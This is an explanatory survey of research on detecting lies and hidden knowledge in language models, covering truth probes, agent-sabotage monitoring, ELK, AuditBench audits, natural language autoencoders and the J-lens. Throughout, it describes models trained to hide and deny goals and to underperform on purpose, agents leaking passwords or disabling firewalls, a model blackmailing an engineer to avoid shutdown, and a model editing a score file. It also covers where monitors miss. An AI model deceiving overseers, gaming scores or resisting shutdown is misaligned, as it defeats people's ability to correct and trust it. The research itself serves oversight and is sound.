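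One of the resulting models assumes that the user is a woman. It used feminine forms for the speaker when asked to translate a message about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information, but wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it. As in Pinker's account of self-deception, the truth affected the model's behaviour while its answer denied it, but the model could also state that truth in its reasoning.

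The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed the relevant belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, they also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks that drew on the belief indirectly. The gender models acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for a newer one. Models trained to fail mathematics questions in English reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new problems. We shouldn't expect these rates to reach 100%, because the tasks made the belief relevant but did not require it.

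The researchers compared several detectors on these models and on models that had been told to lie about trivia. The Apollo-style probe scores the answer itself. The researchers' own "Did-You-Lie" probe scores the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied. A third method uses only the model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" on 50 unrelated questions, without any activations. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.50.

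| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of this collapse came from the thresholds. On trained lies, the Apollo-style probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so it often ranked lies above honest answers even though its threshold hardly separated them. Another test, which gave a Qwen model without this training the gender instructions in its prompt, helped to explain the rest. The Apollo-style probe did no better than chance on these lies. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training had weakened the signal it relied on. Perhaps a model that has practised a denial many times produces it without representing it as a lie, as Smith and colleagues feared.

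A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. But the researchers had chosen those lies because the reasoning revealed them, which they acknowledge is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method has already detected. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

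### A larger and more varied training set

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, look for knowing falsehoods and leave intent aside. A model $M$ commits a knowing falsehood if its final response asserts at least one statement $s$ such that

$$\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

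which means that the model believes $s$ is false, given everything in the context $C$ before the response. A misleading but true statement does not count. A true statement does count if the model mistakenly believes it to be false.

They accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

1. **Context:** the conversation clearly establishes it, for example through the result of a search.
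2. **Neutral questioning:** the model says it reliably once the researchers remove whatever was pushing it to say the opposite, changing as little else as possible.
3. **Training:** the model learned to predict a body of text that it could not have predicted well without absorbing the fact.

Falsehoods of the first kind are called contextual, and nearly all the others are called introspective. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the label depends on the conversation and not on the model, so one dataset can be used for many models. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained their probes mainly on contextual falsehoods and tested whether the probes could also detect introspective ones.

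Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them ending in a falsehood. They made about three quarters of these by taking an existing conversation, adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and ending with an honest or dishonest reply. "Yes" is honest after an accurate answer and dishonest after a false one. The dataset contains all the combinations in roughly equal numbers, much like the balanced case in the two-number example. In 39,250 conversations, the last reply is a stock phrase whose truth depends entirely on what came before, so a probe cannot classify it from its wording.

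In most of the remaining conversations, models play deception games, lie under instruction or pressure, or continue in the role of a disreputable assistant. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's output.

The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. This figure is based on agreement with Claude Fable 5, which judged the text by a written set of rules, not on what the probed model believes. The sources include MASK, whose scenes Gemini seemed to treat as fiction. Under the rules, playing a role never makes a false assertion truthful. This determines how role-play is labeled, but leaves open whether a model represents a line in a play the same way as a lie.

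Hollinsworth and colleagues also used larger probes. The simplest averages logistic regressions at six layers and has 24,582 parameters for the largest Qwen model they tested. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer with 7.3 million parameters that combines information across tokens and layers. A third, called EFC, also uses how activations vary together across tokens. For most tests, they added a question about honesty, filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. This cancels any general tendency of a conversation to score high or low.

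### Catching sabotage

The first tests involved AI agents that were secretly instructed to do something harmful while carrying out a user's task. In BashArena, a set of computer administration tasks, the harmful tasks included leaking passwords and disabling a firewall. The table shows the share of steps from the start of the sabotage onwards that were flagged, using thresholds that produced false alarms on 1% of other steps.

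| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the transcript | The agent's own model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

The probe's AUROC was only slightly higher than Haiku's (98.0% versus 97.6% on the Qwen agent). Its advantage is concentrated at low false-alarm rates, where a practical monitor would have to operate. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per step may be too high, because the Qwen agent averaged about 66 steps per task. If false alarms occurred independently, an honest run of that length would trigger at least one about half the time.

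The probes also had one advantage in this comparison, because the instruction to commit sabotage was in the agent's context, where it could affect the activations, but the text monitors did not see it. The probes could not succeed by detecting the instruction alone, because the honest examples included the steps that each saboteur took before it began the sabotage. Still, these agents had been told about the plan they were hiding, so the tests provide little evidence about whether probes can detect a truth that appears nowhere in the context.

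### Lies that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran three kinds of test on introspective falsehoods, where the visible conversation does not show whether the model is lying.

In one test, they chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that pointed either to that answer or to a different one. They kept the cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial probe's threshold was meant to produce 5% false alarms. On all but the two weakest models, the probe caught 53–97% of the lies and wrongly flagged 0–7% of honest answers. On those two, it also flagged many honest answers. When the written reasoning was left out, the simplest probe caught at most 42% of the lies on any model.

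Another test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. On every model except the smallest, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 98%. On Kimi K3, the axial and EFC probes caught every lie at their preset thresholds without a false alarm, while the simplest probe caught 17%. However, another model labeled the answers by judging whether they were false, and the researchers didn't separately check what each tested model believed. They also discarded 81–92% of the answers as neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive. Each model's honest answers came from between 2 and 22 of the 90 questions, so the probes may have responded partly to the topic.

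The hardest test used seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, and an eighth that secretly promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs. The researchers asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have. The models denied having any of these goals, but only the denials about their own goals were lies. The researchers compared the axial probe with the model's "self-report", which is how strongly the model favours "No" over "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. The last two columns show the share of lies caught when false alarms were limited to 2%.

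| Hidden behaviour | Probe's AUROC | Caught by the probe | Caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoids requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
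| Fails mathematics questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The median detection rate was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report, so a high AUROC did not guarantee that the probe caught most lies. The success of self-report matters for theories of self-deception because the method depends only on what the model is inclined to say. When it works, information about the truth has reached the part of the network that produces the model's words, even if the model still answers "Yes".

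The paper calls this deception "unverbalized", but the models had often verbalised it in their reasoning. The researchers included a lie about a hidden goal only if the reasoning revealed it, and they removed the reasoning before applying the probe. In the test with hints, Kimi K3 and the Nemotron models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in at least 98% of the dishonest cases. These tests show that a probe can work without access to the reasoning, but not that it would catch a lie that the model never admits even in its reasoning, which is the case that worries Smith and colleagues most.

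The probes did improve on the earlier ones. On the seven shared models, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe in the original study. This comparison kept the reasoning that revealed the goal. When that reasoning was removed and a question about truthfulness was added, the median for the same seven models was 0.90. The studies also used different questions and honest examples, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the larger training set and the more complex probe.

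### Familiarity again

A probe's score in the tests of hidden goals might reflect a familiar topic rather than a lie, just as the skin responses in the voice-recognition experiments might have reflected familiarity. During training, each model had practised denying its own goal but had little or no practice with the other goals.

The Bird Labs model provides a control for this. The researchers trained it to promote the company only when a line in its prompt identifies the user as a business customer. When the line identifies the user as being on a free plan, the model behaves normally, and its denial of any hidden goal is arguably true. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Familiarity with the topic cannot explain the difference, because the network, the topic and the kind of denial were the same. The probe must have responded to something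 that depended on whether the goal was active, which is closer to a belief than anything the skin response showed.

The same result limits what a probe can detect in a safety test. If a model's harmful goal becomes active only in certain circumstances, a probe applied in other circumstances may find nothing.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also use dependence on context to explain their worst result, which came from a model that fails mathematics questions on purpose. They suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when it has no mathematics to do. When they put an example of a deliberate failure earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The example may have activated the belief, as they propose, or it may have made the lie easier to detect by putting the evidence in the context. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with their labels. They counted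 the model's denials of the goal as lies because its reasoning just before each denial revealed the goal. If that reasoning is good evidence of belief, the probe missed 95% of the lies at the 2% false-alarm limit. Otherwise, the labels for the other models in the test are also less reliable.

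## Eliciting latent knowledge in words

A truth probe tests a single question, which the researcher has to choose in advance. An investigator who does not yet know what a model might be concealing needs a more open-ended method that expresses the information inside the model in sentences. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains why this is hard. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe or like to hear.

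### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then searching for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened. You On AI Field Guide's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* summarises the standard example, in which a thief steals a diamond from a vault and replaces the camera feed with a recording of the diamond on its pedestal. A model that predicts the feed well may represent the theft, because the theft explains what the camera will show.

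Models pick up such knowledge without anyone asking for it. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the example of a video model that infers objects' positions and velocities because they help it predict the next frame.

An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that takes the predictor's activations and answers questions about them in plain language. People would supply the training answers in cases they can check. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well:

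- A direct translator works out what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts that into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the feed would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Let $z$ be the predictor's activations, $t(z)$ the answer they represent, and $m(z)$ the answer a person would give. Because people write the labels, training penalises a reporter whenever its answer differs from $m(z)$. If people are right in every training case, $t(z)$ and $m(z)$ are always the same and neither reporter makes an error. If a tampered camera has fooled them in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, the error rates are

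$$\text{translator: } \varepsilon, \qquad \text{simulator: } 0$$

Adding harder cases can therefore make the problem worse, and a test set labelled by the same people cannot reveal it. The two reporters give different answers only when the diamond is gone but the feed looks normal, which is when the owner most needs the right answer.

The translator may also have no simple fact to translate. If a model has inferred a user's gender, the researcher shares the concept and knows what to look for. But a model that predicts camera images might track quantities that no human has a word for, none of which matches "the diamond". Someone would have to decide which combinations of those quantities count as the diamond being in the vault. The simulator avoids this difficulty because human beliefs are already in human concepts. That might make it easier to learn than the translator, so training might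 favour it even if every label were correct. Christiano argues that a method would be valuable even if it worked only in the easiest cases, where the model's knowledge is fairly obvious and simple to put into human terms.

ELK requires much less than self-deception does. Nobody needs to have rewarded the predictor for hiding the theft, and the predictor makes no statement about the diamond that could be a lie. Its knowledge stays latent because it learned to output images and nobody has built a way to question it. The predictor has no second self either. A human simulator that gives a false answer has something like a motive, because training rewarded it for agreeing with people, but its answer doesn't affect the predictor's representation of the theft. Like Pinker's two-representation account, ELK does assume that an accurate representation exists somewhere.

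### Tests with a known answer

To test whether a method recovers latent knowledge, researchers need models whose knowledge they can establish by other means. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models trained to make errors only when the context contains a particular mark. Such a model answers correctly without the mark, so it can probably still work out the right answer when the mark is present, although the mark might stop it from doing so. Researchers can then check whether their method recovers the right answer in marked contexts.

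Other researchers train models to keep secrets. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues compared ways of extracting such secrets, some using the model's activations and others only its text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of comparison to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then trained all of them not to confess.

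An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many prompts | 53.2% |
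| Writing the start of the model's reply, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Another model wrote the varied prompts for the three best tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, none of the three did better than chat alone.

Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

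Two of the three best tools have the model write something other than the assistant's reply. One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When such a model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this led the agent to the secret. Training had kept the secret out of the assistant's replies but not out of everything the model could write. The plain-text result, 86.6% on the easiest models, needs more caution because a model that learned from documents may reproduce parts of them whether or not it uses what they describe.

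Activation tools can score low even when the activations contain the relevant information. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into learned features, picked out features for competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In other cases a tool helped a lot. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and on an easy version the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 14 of 16 using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

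Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often falsely confessed to misalignment. A confession obtained by altering a model's activations therefore does not necessarily reveal latent knowledge.

### Training a model to describe activations

AuditBench did not cover two methods that Anthropic published later in 2026. The first, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it as follows:

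1. Record an activation $h$ while the target model reads a text, typically about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. Put the activation into the prompt of a second model, the verbalizer, in place of one token. The verbalizer writes a description $d$.
3. Give only the description to a third model, the reconstructor, which tries to reproduce the original activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors.

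The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. Together they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(d)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $R(d)$ is the reconstructed activation. The researchers report success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture, which reached 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs.

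Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus a passage and asked what a language model reading it must be "thinking about" at the end. This stage alone raised the score to 0.3–0.4. They also added a penalty to discourage the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

The main reward does not depend on whether a person would agree with the description, so it does not directly train the verbalizer to be a human simulator in the ELK sense. But the first stage trains it on another model's guesses about what a reader would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The later training corrects a bias only if the bias makes the reconstruction worse, and a false sentence that the reconstructor ignores barely lowers the verbalizer's reward.

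### Do the descriptions match the activations?

Nobody has an independent translation of an activation to compare with the NLA's description. The researchers therefore tested the descriptions indirectly, in several ways.

Most of the information in the descriptions seems to lie in what the words ordinarily mean, rather than in a private code that the verbalizer and reconstructor might have developed. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

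In another experiment, a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at one token. This made odd answers more common than a random change to the activation did. The edit did not replace any word for odd or even, so it probably did more than promote a particular word. The behaviour itself is fragile, however, and did not seem to occur in the publicly available version of Opus.

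The most practical evidence comes from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that some training examples had paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such examples.

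The team also looked for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its good behaviour reveals little about how it would act elsewhere. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if the description of any token referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. It happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

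These percentages mostly moved in the expected direction when the researchers changed the model's activations or the prompts, but they do not measure how strongly the model believed it was in a test. Steering the activations towards the idea of a test raised the percentage on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural never raised the percentage, although some of the decreases were too small to distinguish from noise.

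Asking the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test would be easier, but Shkolnikov points out that the question changes the model's state before it answers, so the answer may express a suspicion the model formed only when asked. An NLA avoids this problem by reading activations from the original response.

The NLA can still miss a suspicion that appears in the model's written reasoning. In a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA's descriptions showed suspicion less often than the written reasoning did. This is partly because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens sampled from a response thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not include it.

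NLA descriptions also contain false claims. One description of a poem quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims about ordinary texts the target model had read. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

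All of those checks compare claims with text that a researcher can read. No such record exists for checking a claim that the model is planning to mislead someone, and nobody knows whether the error rate is similar. The researchers advise looking for repeated themes and confirming them with another method. Compute also limits the method, since the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

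### An audit with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave NLAs to an AI auditor investigating a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model had read invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited the scoring system.

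Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without NLAs, even when they had other interpretability tools. Most audits still failed, and the improvement depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

The source of the information in the winning descriptions is less clear. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights had been trained on the same invented documents. It might have decoded the motive from the activation, or the activation might have contained only a hint, with the verbalizer filling in the rest from its training. An auditor trying to identify the motive can use the description either way, but a researcher who wants to know whether the motive was active when the model wrote a particular recipe needs to distinguish the two.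 The researcher could test this with a verbalizer copied from a model that was never trained on the documents.

### Using the J-lens to investigate a model

Anthropic's second method, the J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. It doesn't use a second language model to interpret the activation, so no interpreter can fill gaps from its own memory. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a version of the blackmail test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared in the lens as the model read about the affair, and "survival" appeared as it read about the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" had appeared before any of these words.

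To see whether this recognition affected the model's behavior, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words. They ran the test 180 times with the removal and 180 times without it. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13. In the great majority of runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

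In his external commentary on the paper, Nanda accepts that the effect is probably real but offers a more mundane explanation for some of it. Removing these directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake", and what it writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of removing an unspoken suspicion from the effect of stopping the model from writing about one.

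Other examples come from an audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens while it typed the false figures. In another, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one. "Hiding" appeared before the wrong answer had arrived. The researchers attribute this to a system prompt that described tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the word might have mistaken it for a sign that the model intended to deceive.

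Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks through training that began with documents about particular cheats. The researchers gave it ordinary requests, such as writing a program to check credit card numbers, and started its reply with "I". At that token, the lens mostly showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", while for a comparison model it showed "code" and "request".

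Much of this signal was already present after the model had read the documents, before it had earned any reward for cheating. The words also appeared when the request involved no test to cheat on. They distinguish this model from a normal one but do not show that it meant to deceive this particular user. Nanda is not very impressed by the result because he suspects that misalignment this broad is easy to detect.

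Nanda is much more impressed by the result for the second model, which came from the same earlier research as the target of the NLA audit and also concealed an aim of pleasing biased reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens output even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model, and the older logit lens did not reveal them in the misaligned one. He cautions that narrow training may make a model constantly represent the subject of that training, which would make it easier to audit than a model whose hidden aim had developed on its own.

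### Misses and false alarms

Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour than for confirming them. The lens has misses and false positives, and he also expects people to misread some of the words it produces. He adds that hardly any existing interpretability technique meets a higher standard. If the lens suggested that a model had recognised a test, he would become moderately more confident that it had.

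In real audit transcripts, Gurnee and colleagues scored each position by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared in the J-lens compared with a hundred unrelated words. An NLA-based check had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions as showing unspoken suspicion of a test, and the J-lens score separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 85%. That is respectable agreement, but flagged positions are so rare that even a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 940 false alarms, nearly five for every flagged position. Some of these might be real suspicions that the NLA had missed, since neither method provides ground truth.

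The researchers also compared the two methods by giving them to an automated investigator, which had to assess 18 claims about Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. Another model scored its answers and evidence out of ten. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts but worse on the other two, with 4.5 against 10.0 on the transcript with the reward for even numbers and 6.0 against 9.9 on the one with the Russian reply. The comparison favours the NLA because the accepted answers came from the original NLA study.

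The Russian case shows how outside evidence can help settle a disagreement between the methods. At the positions the investigator checked before "vodka", the J-lens showed no words specific to Russian, so the investigator concluded that the model did not yet represent the user as Russian. The NLA's descriptions indicated that it did. The champagne experiment and the faulty training data support the NLA, so the J-lens probably missed this representation.

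AuditBench does not show how either method would compare with the easier approach of prompting a model in many different ways. The NLA audit used a different target and a stricter standard of success, so its 12–15% cannot be compared with AuditBench's 58%. AuditBench gives a reason to test both methods on models strongly trained not to confess, because the other activation tools stopped helping on those models.

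Both methods also produce words, so they may miss knowledge that isn't available in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a trained-in misbehaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues raise a related concern that the J-lens may miss a misbehaviour the model has practised so often that it no longer involves the J-space. It would be even harder to elicit knowledge from a predictor whose concepts do not match ours, because an accurate account of its activations might not mention a diamond.

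## When the internal representation is itself false

A lie detector that compares what a model asserts with what it represents as true will not flag a false assertion that the model represents as true.

In the two-number example, the balanced probe, with direction (4, 0), gave a knowing falsehood at (−2, 3) a score of −8. Now suppose that training has flipped the first number, which tracks truth, for one false claim, so that the model represents a faulty product as faultless. When the model asserts this, the activation is (2, 3) and the score is

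$$4 \times 2 + 0 \times 3 = +8$$

An honest assertion of a true statement has exactly the same activation. No change to the probe's direction or threshold could separate the two.

If a model gets an event wrong because its training data ends too early, Smith and colleagues would not expect a detector to flag it, so a detector that does not flag it is not malfunctioning.

Real distortions are often less complete than a flipped number. They fall into four kinds, which the example can represent as follows:

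| Distortion | First number in this context | First number in other contexts | Probe's score in this context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth overwritten everywhere | 2 | 2 | +8 |
| Truth overridden in one context | 2 | −2 | +8 |
| Partial shift | −1, for example | Varies | −4 |
| Truth never learned | 0 with no view, 2 with a false one | The same | 0 or +8 |

### Facts implanted by training

To study overwritten truths, researchers need models whose false beliefs they already know. They usually create such models by synthetic document finetuning, which is training on invented documents that take a false fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this training changes a model by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each one, they described a world in which the fact was true and had a language model write about 40,000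 textbook passages, news articles and other documents set in that world. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They measured depth of belief in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
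- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Representation** is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for things it really knows.

The implanted beliefs mostly did well on all three, except for the most absurd facts. Longer reasoning did not remove the beliefs. One model gave 350°F as the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The model had retained the correct figure, but only as what other people recommend.

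For the third measure, the team trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the original. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the original as false. For most facts, the result flipped this way, as the number did in the example.

They then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They added 20 facts they had not implanted, trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60, and tested it on the one left out. This adversarial probe looks for any direction that still marks implanted falsehoods as false.

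| Kind of false fact | Example | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly classified as true | Missed all |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly classified as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly classified as true | Caught |
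| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often classified as true | Caught |

The probe fails most clearly on the recent events, but these are poor examples of overwriting because the model had never learned the truth about them. Three earlier events are therefore the best evidence that training can replace a known truth so thoroughly that no linear probe of this kind detects a difference. These were also minor facts, and the original training data probably contained little evidence for them.

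The adversarial probe's successes also call for cautious interpretation. Building the probe requires implanted facts already labelled true or false, which a developer worried about an unknown distortion would not have. The direction it finds may also not represent disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues broke that direction down into features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have been responding to their style.

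Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the J-lens to check implanted facts. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens while a small Qwen model produced or read an answer based on a false fact. After a model was trained on documents about one false fact, the lens showed no sign of falsity for that fact, but it still did for false facts the model had not been trained on. A developer who validated the lens on unrelated falsehoods would therefore find it working normally and could still miss the implanted one.

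### What an implanted belief leaves behind

A model that passes these tests may still hold the original belief. Slocum and colleagues' model, which believed that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, looked for remnants in what a model learns next. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can start misbehaving far more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling the model during this training that cheating is acceptable can prevent the wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as a helpful way to expose flaws in training tasks. The model came to endorse this view, even in debates and under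 hostile prompts, and approved of its own cheating.

They then rewarded the model for solving 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so cheating could earn the reward. Models that had read the documents ended up more misaligned than models that had not. Their average scores on ten measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models that had not read them. A prompt with the same message did protect models that had not read the documents.

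When the documents instead linked cheating to a previously unrelated ethical stance, models that learned to cheat did adopt the stance. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training adds new associations more predictably than it overrides old ones. Their evidence concerns a judgement about conduct, which may be harder to dislodge than the date of a golfer's decision. But it is still a reason to doubt that a model has lost a truth merely because its outputs no longer state that truth, defend it or use it in reasoning.

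### Truths overridden in one context

Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant facts by prompting alone, using the most persuasive of 20 system prompts for each fact. The ordinary probe again classified most of the false facts as true and the true versions as false. But the prompted models often gave up their claims under pressure, whereas the models trained on documents kept them. The probe can therefore give the same result whether training has replaced a truth or a prompt has temporarily overridden it.

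A probe can also make it look as though a prompt has changed what the model represents when it hasn't. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They kept only questions that each model answered correctly in its usual assistant role, and counted anything that contradicted those answers as a lie, even if the character would believe it.

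Many probes did well when each answer appeared under the prompt that had produced it. A probe could do this just by detecting the character's prompt, so the researchers also put the assistant's true answers and the character's false ones under the same character prompt. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Under the original prompts | Under the same character prompt |
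|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Trained on honest and deceptive role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Trained on true and false statements in chats | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| The researchers' own | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.33 means that the Did-You-Lie probe usually rated the character's falsehoods as more honest than the facts. Another probe could still recover the assistant's view from the same model (last row), which rules out the explanation that the model had absorbed the character's beliefs.

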